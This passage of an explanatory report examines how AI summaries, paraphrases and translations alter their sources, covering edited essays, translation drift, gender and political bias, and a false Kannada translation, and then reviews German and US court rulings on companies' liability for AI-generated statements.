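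Another approach is to check each sentence before the reader sees it, and delete, rewrite or mark any that the sources do not support. Based on Xu and colleagues' results, a perfect checker that applied their standard would remove 11% of claims but change 58% of overviews. Checking also takes time and computing power, and real checkers miss errors. Deleting a sentence can create new problems if it contained a warning or explained the sentence after it.

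A stricter system could withhold any answer with an unsupported claim. In Oumi's test, this would have hidden 842 correct answers and left 630. It would not have reliably caught wrong answers, because the cited text supported about half the claims in incorrect overviews. A checker that compares an answer with its sources cannot correct errors in those sources, and it would pass the Elmford sentence.

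The system can also decline to answer when it finds too little support. NeevaAI did so for 22.7% of Liu and colleagues' queries, though they found that declining more often was not associated with better results. Assistants have since become less likely to decline. In the EBU and BBC study, they refused only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in the earlier BBC research. The study also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that chatbots' non-response rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later. NewsGuard saw this as one reason chatbots gave more false information about the news.

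NeevaAI could decline to answer more easily than a chatbot could, because its answers appeared on an ordinary search page, where people still had the links when it wrote nothing. A chatbot could do something similar by showing the clinic's sentence and the newspaper's sentence separately, each under its own link. Readers would have to decide whether the two were connected, but they could see who had said what.

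## What do paraphrase and translation change?

A user who asks for a paraphrase or translation supplies a text and wants all of it back in other words, so the assistant doesn't have to decide which facts to include, as it does when answering a question. These tasks are therefore a good test of whether new wording alone makes a system an author. A perfect paraphrase of the clinic's note would express the clinic's claims in the system's sentences. In practice, models often change the claims as well, and a translation sometimes has to add information that the grammar of the new language requires.

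### Essays that AI wrote

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) covers both essays that people wrote with AI and finished essays that AI then edited. Only the results for the edited essays are about rewording.

In the first study, 100 native English speakers in the United States each wrote an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" Fifty-five of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Twelve of the 55 declined to let it write any of their essay.

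| Group | People | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 45 | No access |
| Light users | 28 | Had the model write less than 40% of the text, or used it only for information and advice |
| Heavy users | 27 | Had the model write more than that |

Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each essay argued for the idea, argued against it or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the control group's essays had been neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also rated their own essays as less creative and less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays. Light users' ratings and essays resembled those of the control group.

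The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem. The researchers infer that the AI-written essays failed to convey what their users thought, but to show that, they would need to know what the heavy users thought beforehand.

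The paper also examined reviews of about 9,000 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Each submission had one review that a detection tool classified as human-written and one it classified as AI-written. The AI-written reviews gave an average score of 4.43, against 4.13 for the human ones. The gap is 0.3 points, although the paper's abstract describes it as "a full point".

### Essays that AI edited

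The editing experiment used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on each draft, and the students then revised their work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare each model's revision with the student's.

The models replaced far more of the wording than the students did. One measure compares how often each word occurs before and after editing, with 0 meaning no change. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. When asked for a general revision, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives. The students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less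 than 5%.

The researchers also converted each essay into a vector that represents its meaning. The students' revisions shifted these vectors slightly, in various directions. Revisions by all three models shifted them further, and in much the same direction. However, the vectors also reflect style, so a large shift does not prove that an essay's argument changed.

Individual edits are better evidence of that. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion, which no longer followed. The edit also dropped "perhaps" and added that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

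In another essay, the student listed four objections to self-driving cars before concluding in favour of them. GPT-5 mini's general revision kept the conclusion but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology was imperfect and would need regulation. A reader could no longer tell that the student had considered accidents or lost profits in other industries.

The models received the expert's comments even when told to correct only the grammar. Some comments concerned content, so a model may have acted on them instead of its instructions. But they can't explain all the changes, because emotional language changed more when the models worked without the comments. The paper's evidence of changed arguments is qualitative, so it doesn't show how often a grammar check reverses a claim. Still, even one reversal shows that a user can't safely assume a request for corrections will leave the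 argument unchanged.

### What repeated rewriting does

A small change in one edit can become a large one if another system rewrites the result. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 passages of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections (news, book summaries and film scripts). After each round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet split the new English version into separate facts and checked them against the original.

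One news story was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. The table shows what happened when Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated the story into Thai and back.

| Round | What the story had become |
|---|---|
| 2 | A single stone slab fell, and the car was worth "up to" £50,000 |
| 10 | A bus received a $50,000 fine after a large rock came off it |
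| 50 | The bus received $50,000 in compensation after a rock struck it |
| 100 | A small car received the compensation |

Errors accumulate because the model sees only the latest version. Once a version gives the £50,000 as the fine instead of the car's value, a perfectly faithful translation will preserve the mistake. Even if 98% of the facts survived each round, only 82% would be left after ten rounds and 13% after a hundred.

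The intermediate language made a large difference. On the news articles, Llama lost accuracy roughly four times as fast through Thai as through French. In the most complicated test, two models took turns translating, and each round passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order before returning to English. After ten rounds, or 50 translations, the original supported only about 5% of the facts in the final English text.

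Accuracy also fell steadily without translation, when models were told to rephrase 30 news articles in English and preserve their full meaning.

The loss slowed when the instructions prohibited additions, omissions and changes. It also slowed at a lower temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. With the temperature almost at zero, accuracy fell during the first two rounds of translation between English and French and then held steady. This is probably because a model that nearly always picks the most likely word soon reaches a version of the text that further rounds leave unchanged. This result suggests that distortion can stop early, although the paper describes it as unavoidable.

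The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and larger ones would probably lose less. Few texts are translated 100 times, but the lorry story had already changed by the second round, and an article could easily be translated, summarised and paraphrased before someone reads it.

### Choices that a language forces

Thai nouns don't have to show whether they are singular or plural, which is probably why "slabs" became one slab. The model may have had to guess the number when it translated the text back into English. Many translations involve such guesses. According to *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026), a source text may not specify gender, number or politeness even when the target language requires it.

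Take the sentence "The doctor visited you", with no other context, and translate it into the Spanish of Spain.

| What the English leaves open | Forms to choose from |
|---|---|
| Whether the doctor is a man or a woman | *el doctor*, *la doctora* |
| Whether "you" is one person or several, on familiar or formal terms and, if formal, of which gender | *te*, *os*, *lo*, *la*, *los*, *las* |
| Whether this was one completed visit or a habit | *visitó*, *visitaba* |

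That gives 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 Spanish sentences, even without regional variants. "El doctor te visitó" presents the doctor as a man, "you" as one person the speaker knows well, and the visit as complete. The English sentence specifies none of this, so a strict entailment test would classify all 24 translations as hallucinations.

A test that no translation can pass can't distinguish good translations from bad ones. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* proposes judging a translation against both the meaning of the source and what the target language can express. When the target language forces a choice, several versions may be equally faithful, and the translator's choice isn't a fact about the source. But if the translator could naturally leave the matter open, settling it without evidence adds information. For example, translating "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor" is a forced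 choice if the doctor's gender is unknown, but a mistake if the previous sentence called the doctor "she".

Other pairs of languages force other choices. Japanese speakers often omit the subject of a sentence, so an English translation has to supply one, and *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) notes that systems often choose the wrong pronoun or confuse who did what to whom. Japanese verbs also express respect and social distance in ways that English verbs do not, and systems translating from English often misjudge the level. Some languages require a verb to show whether the speaker saw an event or only heard about it, so a translator has to specify how the writer knows about the event, even if the original doesn't say.

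Information of this kind can also disappear when no grammar rule requires it. Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025), in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation*, found that machine translation narrowed a text's range of meaning, especially in words about knowledge, while human translation did not. The words "may be due to chance" in the clinic's note are of this type, and the note's meaning depends on them.

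### Gender defaults

Models tend to use masculine forms when a translation must specify a gender that the source leaves open. Their errors therefore don't balance out over many translations, as they roughly would if the choices were random. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, a 2020 study, examined how Google Translate handled Hungarian sentences such as "ő egy orvos", which can mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor". Earlier studies had found that such tools tended to default to men.

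Newer systems still do this. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested translations from Basque, which does not mark gender in this way, into Spanish and French. All the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, favoured masculine forms for occupations. The preference varied by occupation, but overall it exaggerated the real imbalance between men and women at work.

This is partly convention. Spanish and French speakers traditionally use the masculine when they don't know someone's gender, so a reader may not conclude that the person is a man. But the convention doesn't apply when the source gives the person's gender. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) tested such cases with WinoMT, a 2019 set of English sentences in which a pronoun reveals the gender of someone with a named occupation. They had Llama 2 and two models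 derived from it translate the sentences into Italian. TowerBase is Llama 2 with further training on texts for translation, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase further trained to follow translation instructions.

| Model | Men translated correctly | Women translated correctly | Both correct in a matched pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% |

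The last column is the most informative. A matched pair is the same sentence with "he" and with "she", and a model passes only if it gets both right. A model that makes every librarian a woman would be right about half the librarians but would pass none of these pairs. Training the model to follow instructions tripled its pass rate, though it made the model slightly worse at translating sentences about men.

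These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones presumably use pronouns better. But in September 2025, ChatGPT still translated a housekeeper as a woman when the English pronoun was "he", and a farmer as a man when the pronoun was "she".

Models also assign gender when grammar does not require it. In *ProText* (2026), GPT and Gemini models reworked long texts and sometimes gave the writer a gender that the text had never mentioned, in line with stereotypes. They also sometimes replaced "he" with neutral wording, but never when a man had a stereotypically male job.

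### Political texts

Translating a political text involves choosing between words that refer to the same thing but signal different loyalties. For example, "Judea and Samaria" is the Israeli government's name for most of the West Bank, and a translator who replaces one name with the other may change which side the writer seems to be on. *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation* (Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky, 2026) examines this and similarly loaded terms, such as "terrorist" and "militant", in translations between Hebrew and English. ChatGPT-4's translations leaned left in English and right in Hebrew, while those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 stayed closer to their sources.

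Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026), in *Biases in Translation*, tested twelve models for changes of this kind, partly with McNemar's test. The test ignores texts whose stance stays the same and compares the numbers that change in each direction:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose that in translation, b = 40 texts opposing a policy come to support it, while c = 20 supporting it come to oppose it. The result is (40 − 20)²/(40 + 20), or about 6.7. A result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance, so this translator probably has a slant. If 30 texts changed in each direction, the result would be 0, even though the translator would still have reversed the opinions of 60 writers. The test detects slant, so an unreliable translator can pass it.

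None of the twelve models reliably preserved stance in every translation direction tested. This standard is demanding, since a model can miss it by failing on just one language pair, but it is the right one for a platform that offers all of those pairs to its users.

A translator can also treat political groups unequally by translating some groups' speeches badly. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, had five open models translate European Parliament speeches between 21 languages. For each pair of languages, they ranked eight political groups by translation quality, giving 7 points to the best and 0 to the worst. If a model treated all groups alike, each would average about 3.5. With Llama 3.1 70B, the main centre-right group averaged 5.8 points by one measure of quality, the main centre-left group 5.5, and the radical left 0.3.

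Ranks can make small gaps look large. When one of the models translated into English, its scores based on overlap with human translations ranged only from 39.8 to 41.6 across the groups. Differences in topic explain some of the gap, but the researchers found that party had a separate effect. A follow-up, *On the Political Fairness of Multilingual Large Language Models*, reports that translation quality correlated with how predictable the text was to the model after its initial training. The large parties may therefore do better because the models were trained on more text like theirs.

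Models also make political choices that they could leave to the user. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate a recipe into the language of "the enemy", "the aggressor", "the coloniser" or "the neighbour" without naming a language. The models usually picked one. All eight translated recipes into Russian for some Ukrainian requests and into Arabic for some Hebrew requests. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the most likely to ask what the user meant.

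Few people would make such a request, and the researchers warn that a model's choice of language does not reveal a political view. The models also did not have to choose, because they could have asked which language the user wanted. Spanish grammar, by contrast, requires a translator to decide whether the doctor is a man.

### A false report of a chief minister's death

On 15 July 2025, Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a message in Kannada on Facebook and Instagram mourning the actress B. Saroja Devi, who had died the day before. Meta, which owns both platforms, automatically translated it into English. *Meta Apologises to Karnataka CM Over Translation Glitch Declaring Him 'Dead'* (Majumdar, 2025) quotes the translation, which began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday multilingual star, senior actress B." A second sentence described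 someone paying last respects to "Sarojadevi's earthly body".

The message mentioned a chief minister, an actress and a death, but the translation connected the death to the wrong person, possibly because of word order. In Kannada, a clause that describes a noun comes before it, so "who passed away yesterday" would naturally stand between the minister's name and the actress's. The translation seems to have kept that order, so in English the minister appears to be the one who died. It also seems to have treated the full stop after the initial "B." as the end of a sentence.

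Chief Minister Siddaramaiah's media adviser emailed Meta on 16 July. According to The Week's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* (2025), the state government asked the company to suspend automatic translation from Kannada until it was reliably more accurate. Siddaramaiah also warned the public that such translations were often wrong.

The next day, Meta apologised and told the Press Trust of India that it had "fixed an issue that briefly caused this inaccurate Kannada translation" (Capital Business, *Meta apologises after auto-translated post declares India minister 'dead'*, 2025). When CNN (2025) looked at the Instagram post on the Friday, the translation no longer described the minister as dead, but it was still wrong, because it had the actress "who passed away yesterday" as the person who "paid his last respects".

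In an earlier case, 404 Media reported that Instagram had translated a harmless profile, which contained the word "Palestinian" and an Arabic phrase praising God, as "Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". The software had added an accusation to what people wrote about themselves. Meta said it had fixed a problem that "briefly caused" the translations, almost the same words it used in the later case.

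### Readers who cannot check

People who need a translation usually can't check it against the original, as they could with an English summary of an English article, because they can't read the original language. Siddaramaiah's Kannada-speaking followers could see the error at once, but many of those who relied on the English had only its broken grammar as a sign that something was wrong.

Better translation systems can make errors harder to notice. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), experts assessed three commercial models' translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. The translations were broadly reliable for the main ideas of his explanatory prose, but fluent English could hide serious errors in technical terms. The study advises people who don't read Greek to check such terms against other scholarship and not to use a single AI translation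 as evidence.

A reader can also check a translation by getting another from a second system or by translating the first one back. Agreement is only weak evidence, since models share defaults, such as defaulting to men. Translating "El doctor te visitó" back into English gives "The doctor visited you", which matches the original but shows none of the choices made in the Spanish translation.

### How human translators handle the same problem

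Because clients often can't check a translation, professional translators have norms about their duties to clients. The Translator's Charter, which the International Federation of Translators adopted in 1963, makes the translator solely responsible for the translation and requires it to be faithful. It distinguishes fidelity from literal translation, so a translator may adapt the wording to preserve the original's meaning and effect. This responsibility covers how well the translation matches the original. Someone who translates a politician's speech is responsible for translating a promise correctly, but not for whether the politician keeps it.

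People can still disagree about what fidelity requires, for example whether to soften an insult that would sound harsher in the new language. Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *ETHICA-MT*, tested models on conflicts between approaches to translation ethics and found that the models mostly favoured faithful representation of the source. This is also the Charter's position, but the studies of gender and political stance show that models don't always represent the source faithfully.

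Copyright law also separates wording from content. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, protects a translation as an original work without affecting the rights in the text it translates. But the translator of a memoir doesn't claim to have lived the life it describes. In Goffman's terms, the translator shares the role of author, while the memoirist remains the principal. Someone can therefore become an author by rewording a text without asserting what it says. The translator does claim that the new text conveys the old one, and a reader who doesn't know the source language has to take that on trust.

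When a translation can't preserve everything in the original, translators can add a note. *Translating the Untranslatable* (2026) studied Spanish and Japanese phrases with no close English equivalent, and found that people often preferred translations that added context. An explanation within the sentence reads smoothly but makes the translator's words look like the writer's, while a footnote keeps them separate. Software could add a footnote to its translation of "El doctor te visitó", noting that the English does not give the doctor's gender. A note for every choice the language forces would make a long text hard to read, so the software would have to judge which choices might matter to the reader.

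## Where have courts and lawmakers drawn the line?

Courts in Germany and the United States have mostly asked whether a disputed statement is the company's own or someone else's. A company usually has much more protection from liability when it only passes on other people's statements than when it makes its own. Most rulings on AI-written text are provisional because they come from interim proceedings or the early stages of a lawsuit, and some conflict.

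### The Munich judgment on AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for two AI Overviews about a publishing group (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). The case concerns searches for the group's online shop, Verlagshaus24, together with "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"). Google's autocomplete suggested that word to people who typed the shop's name.

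The first overview, from 20 January, began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It accused the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, demanding payment from people who had already paid, and changing names to avoid being traced. A second overview, six days later, also began with "Yes" and added that the shop sent bills based on phone calls that had never happened. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about a different company and did not mention the publishers.

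The publishers' lawyers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers complained again through its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

In court, Google argued that it had not asserted anything because its search engine had automatically displayed information from other people's websites, as users could see from the links. It said it could therefore be liable only if someone told it about an obvious violation, and that the complaints had not shown one. Google also pointed to bad reviews and forum posts about the publishers, some of which described unjustified payment demands. It said an injunction was unnecessary because the disputed text no longer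 appeared.

### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

The court's first reason was the form of the answer. The overview had its own wording and a structure that none of the linked pages used, with an introduction, a list of the supposed scam's features and advice on what to do. The court attributed this result to Google because only Google could decide whether to offer the AI and could influence its algorithms.

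The court gave more weight to the new claims. No linked page connected the publishers with the dubious companies or accused them of switching between those names. The claim about phone calls evidently came from the law firm's article, but the overview applied it to a company the article was not about. A summary that misuses its source this way is unfaithful by any definition researchers use.

Google's links did not excuse the error. The court accepted that users could compare the overview with the linked pages, and perhaps knew that they should. But a speaker does not usually escape liability for a false statement because listeners could have checked it. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper front pages, which many people read without opening the paper, and to short teasers on websites. The overview made sense on its own and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The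 court added that the feature would be much less useful than Google claimed if people had to check every link.

The court also considered what Google could reasonably do. A search engine cannot ask the author of every page in its index whether the page is accurate, but it can compare an overview with its source pages without contacting anyone. This comparison tests whether the overview is faithful to its sources, though the court did not specify how accurate the test would have to be.

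Finally, the publishers would have had little other protection. They could not sue the linked websites, which had not made the false connection. If Google had to remove only obviously unlawful statements, nobody would have to remove a false statement that took some investigation to disprove.

The judgment leaves open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains. The court said this duty might depend on a complaint, but the publishers had already complained twice. It held that, after a complaint, the duty extends beyond obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of recent rulings, suggests that this may matter more to search companies than the question of whose statement an overview is.

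### Reworded reviews and conclusions left to the reader

Some of the accusations may have had a basis in customer reviews, but the court held in paragraph 81 that Google had at least adopted them as its own, because it had turned them into statements that did not appear word for word in the reviews. Since the statements could seriously damage the publishers' reputation, Google then had to show that they were probably true, and reviews by unknown users were not enough to do so.

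This goes further than the ruling on the false connection, where the overview had departed from its sources. Google could reword a review faithfully and still be responsible for whether the review was true. Copying the review under the reviewer's name would be closer to an ordinary search result. If other courts follow paragraph 81, a company could become responsible for whether a text is true by rewording it, even when its software has not added a claim. The passage is short, though, and the court did not say whether wording such as "some customers complain that" would have changed the outcome.

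The court was more lenient about implied claims. The publishers also wanted to stop Google from saying that they used dubious methods to sell subscriptions and collect debts. Neither overview contained that statement. At most, readers might infer it, and in paragraph 91 the court refused to ban such an inference. Under German law, an implied claim can be unlawful only if it is a claim of fact and readers cannot avoid drawing it from the text. Otherwise, writers would have to anticipate and reject every conclusion a reader might draw.

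The invented sentence about hospital admissions in Elmford would probably pass this test, because a reader could take it to describe a coincidence rather than harm from drug X. The drug X extract that leaves out the placebo group might pass for the same reason. The rule protects free expression, but a company may therefore face no liability for some of the misleading framing that entailment tests don't detect.

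The publishers also lost on a statement in one overview that they worked with a particular debt collection company. The court did not consider the statement damaging in itself, so the publishers had to show that it was false, and they had not done so.

The ruling is an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation but no award of damages. Google said it would appeal, according to the German broadcaster DW, so the ruling may change.

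### How German courts treat older search functions

Google relied on two earlier rulings by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, one from 2018 on ordinary search results and one from 2013 on autocomplete, which suggests further words as someone types a query. LG München I distinguished both from the new case.

| Function | Whose content is it? | When must the operator act? |
|---|---|---|
| Search results (2018 ruling) | The linked websites' | After a specific notice of an obvious violation |
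| Autocomplete (2013 ruling) | The operator's own suggestions | Usually once it knows of a possible violation |
| AI Overviews (Munich, 2026) | The operator's own statements | After a complaint at the latest, even if the violation is not obvious |

The 2018 ruling protects search engines because people could hardly use the internet without them. An operator usually has no relationship with the people who wrote the pages it finds, and a duty to check every page in advance could make search unworkable. The Munich court replied that AI Overviews are a convenience. People can navigate the web with links alone, so liability for the overviews would not remove the function the earlier ruling protected.

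Autocomplete is a closer comparison. Its suggestions draw on what other users have typed, but Google's program processes those queries and forms combinations of words. Long before AI Overviews existed, Germany's Federal Court therefore held that Google was responsible in principle for the suggestions as its own content, but limited its duties to what it could reasonably prevent. The Munich court saw an overview as going further than autocomplete because it answers a question rather than suggesting one.

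### Other German rulings on AI answers

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) took a different view of the same feature. A perfume seller wanted to stop AI Overviews and AI Mode from naming its brands when people asked for cheaper imitations. Under EU trade mark law, it had to show that Google was using the brand names in its own commercial communication.

The court found that Google was not. It reasoned that a normally attentive user would see the AI text as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to create content of its own. This would hold even if the text did not explicitly refer to its sources. The court also found that Google did not steer the content, which depended on what other people had published and how well it matched the query. A claim under unfair competition law failed too, partly because a perfume seller and a search engine do not compete.

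The two outcomes are compatible. The perfume company objected to the mention of its brands, whatever the source of the information, and said its case was not about Google's failure to act after a complaint. The publishers objected to false claims that no source had made. A company can mention a trade mark without using it to sell anything, so Google could win on that point and still be liable for a false statement.

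The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. Each described how an average user understands an AI Overview, but neither cited a survey of users. They also disagreed about control. Google's software selects the pages given to the model, yet the Berlin court wrote that Google had no influence on the selection of sources. The court may have meant only that Google did not favour its advertisers, since the perfume company had produced no evidence that it did.

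Grünecker considers the Berlin approach closer to the traditional distinction between those who provide content and those who pass it on, and warns that treating every generated answer as the company's own could encourage companies to suppress too much. Google made a similar argument in Munich, but the court found that Google had not shown why liability would make AI in search engines impossible.

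A September 2025 decision in Frankfurt is consistent with the later Munich judgment, although the two are sometimes contrasted. The Frankfurt court rejected an application by a group of doctors who objected to an AI Overview about penis enlargement. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit* reports that the judges found the overview "ultimately not false" when read as a whole. They thought it quite possible that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct other businesses, given Google's dominant position in search. The doctors lost because the court did not find the text false, so the decision did not depend on whether Google would be responsible for a false one.

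More recently, a court in Aachen issued an interim injunction against Google over an answer in AI Mode. A search for the name of a doctor and former professor together with "Freistellung" (release from one's duties) produced an answer that attributed a criminal conviction and several employment disputes to him. According to Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, these events concerned another former professor. The doctor informed Google on the day he learned of the answer, but Google said it would take no action. As in Munich, the AI had attached real information to the wrong party, and the person affected had complained to Google before going to court.

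### Section 230 in the United States

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives online services broad immunity by preventing courts from treating them as the publisher or speaker of information that another "information content provider" supplied. The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A text can therefore have more than one provider, and a service that helped create it can lose its immunity.

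Not every contribution has this effect. In a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a website for finding flatmates, the federal appeals court for the western states asked whether a service had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. Correcting a user's spelling or trimming a message for length would not count, but removing "not" from a message saying someone did not steal a work of art would, because the edit creates the accusation.

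Under that test, a service's responsibility for a text it shortens depends mainly on whether the change adds the harmful claim. American law may differ here from paragraph 81 of the Munich judgment. If an AI system faithfully rewords a defamatory review, the reviewer is still the source of the accusation, and an American court could find that the new wording contributed nothing material. This defence is much weaker if the system invents the accusation or attaches it to the wrong company.

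### Two rulings on the same advertising scam

On 24 March 2026, the federal judge Richard Seeborg decided two motions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Both lawsuits, *Bouck* and *Suddeth*, concerned advertisements for Chinese penny stocks in a type of fraud where scammers raise a cheap stock's price by persuading people to buy it, then sell their own shares. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the orders at length.

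| | *Bouck* | *Suddeth* |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's alleged role | Its AI wrote some of the text and made some of the images | Its algorithms helped the advertisements spread |
| Section 230 defence in March | Rejected at that stage | Accepted |
| Result in March | The case continued | The judge dismissed the case |

The *Bouck* plaintiffs said that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that expands an advertiser's message. If an advertiser promised astronomical weekly returns, for example, the tool would add words, images and videos to that promise. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced this language without the scammers' ideas, but he called it "still the creation of Meta" and held that Section 230 did not protect that degree of participation.

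In *Suddeth*, the plaintiffs said that scammers had used their likenesses in fake endorsements and that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. Judge Seeborg held that the scammers alone had chosen to create the endorsements, and that Meta's distribution tools were content-neutral even if they had helped the fraud succeed.

The two cases are close to a controlled comparison because they involved the same judge, company and kind of fraud. The plaintiffs who alleged generation got past the immunity, and those who alleged selection and promotion did not. But at this stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, and nobody had yet proved which words Meta's tool wrote or whether they had deceived anyone.

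Eric Goldman's blog suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 does not cover anything new a model writes, as opposed to material it repeats word for word. That reading is broader than the facts require. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's tool generated some of the false statements, so the judge did not have to decide whether Section 230 applies when a system rewords someone else's claim without changing its meaning.

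Despite the *Bouck* plaintiffs' earlier success, Seeborg dismissed their case on 11 June under a federal law that bars certain state-law claims about securities fraud. The plaintiffs had argued that Meta was not immune because it helped make the false statements. If so, their suit was about false statements that led people to buy shares, which is the kind of claim the securities law covers. The dismissal did not reverse his reasoning about Section 230. In July, another judge in the same district applied the securities law the same way to two related cases.

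### What *Starbuck v. Google* decided

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, sued Google for defamation over 22 statements that he says its AI tools made between August and October 2025. Many were accusations of serious crimes, and he says the tools also invented sources for them. Google did not argue that the statements were true. On 24 July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026).

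In a Delaware state court, Google argued that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the statements, that anyone at Google had acted with the required state of mind, or that he had suffered the necessary harm. The judge found the complaint sufficient on all three points. Under Delaware law, a complaint has to show only that success is possible.

This low standard explains why the judge let Starbuck rely on output from Google's own AI. To show that others saw the statements, Starbuck cites a figure of 2,843,917 users, which he says came from the AI. He also says that its output described its own "deliberate, engineered bias" against people such as him. Google pointed out that he was relying on a tool he otherwise accused of producing constant falsehoods. The judge replied that the output might be accurate on these points, and that the parties could investigate later. A language model's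 output about its own design or its conversations with other users is normally weak evidence, so these allegations may fail once the court examines them.

State of mind will probably be harder for Starbuck to prove at trial. The parties agreed, for this motion, that he is a public figure, so he must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the defendant is a company, the people responsible for the publication must have had that state of mind. No employee reads an AI answer before it appears, so Starbuck relies mainly on warnings. He complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. The judge did not know exactly what the letters said, but thought they might have informed the people responsible.

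Seeborg faced a related problem in *Bouck*, where Meta said that no person had noticed the advertisements looked fraudulent because software had reviewed them. He refused to let the company plead ignorance just because it had given the task to a machine. Eric Goldman's blog criticises him for passing too quickly over the question of when a machine's processing counts as a company's knowledge. Complaints from the people affected avoid some of this difficulty, which may be why they matter in both countries.

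Google also relied on warnings to users that its AI can make mistakes. Such warnings helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 Georgia case. But that court ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, including evidence of what the user had seen. Adams had no such evidence and left the effect of Google's warnings to be decided later.

The ruling leaves open whether an AI company is liable for what its system writes. Google assumed, for the purpose of this motion, that AI output can be defamatory, and the judge took no position on whether Starbuck's claims would succeed. Google did not invoke Section 230, so the ruling also does not address whether that immunity covers AI answers.

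Another American dispute resembles the Munich case more closely. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over a statement in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says there was no such lawsuit. If a court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company would not need to prove actual malice to show that Google was at fault. The case would then depend less on what people at Google knew than on whether Google took reasonable care.

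### Selection as expression

American courts sometimes treat selection as the selector's own expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling on the laws. But the majority explained that choosing and arranging other people's speech in a curated feed can be expression protected by the First Amendment. The majority did not decide how this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

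A platform can therefore argue that its feed is its own expression when a government tries to regulate it, and that the posts are someone else's information when a user sues. These positions can be consistent, because a person can be responsible for an anthology without having written the poems. Courts disagree about when a platform can rely on both. Later in 2024, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia relied on *Moody* to hold that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech and that Section 230 did not protect them. *Suddeth* follows the courts in the western states, which give platforms more protection.

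The Munich court also considered freedom of expression. It classified some of the overview's accusations as opinions, which German law protects more strongly than false statements of fact. But it gave Google's interest less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinions, and nobody at Google had formed the conviction they expressed. Goffman's idea of a principal does not fit this ruling well, because the court held Google responsible for offering the system, whatever anyone at the company believed.

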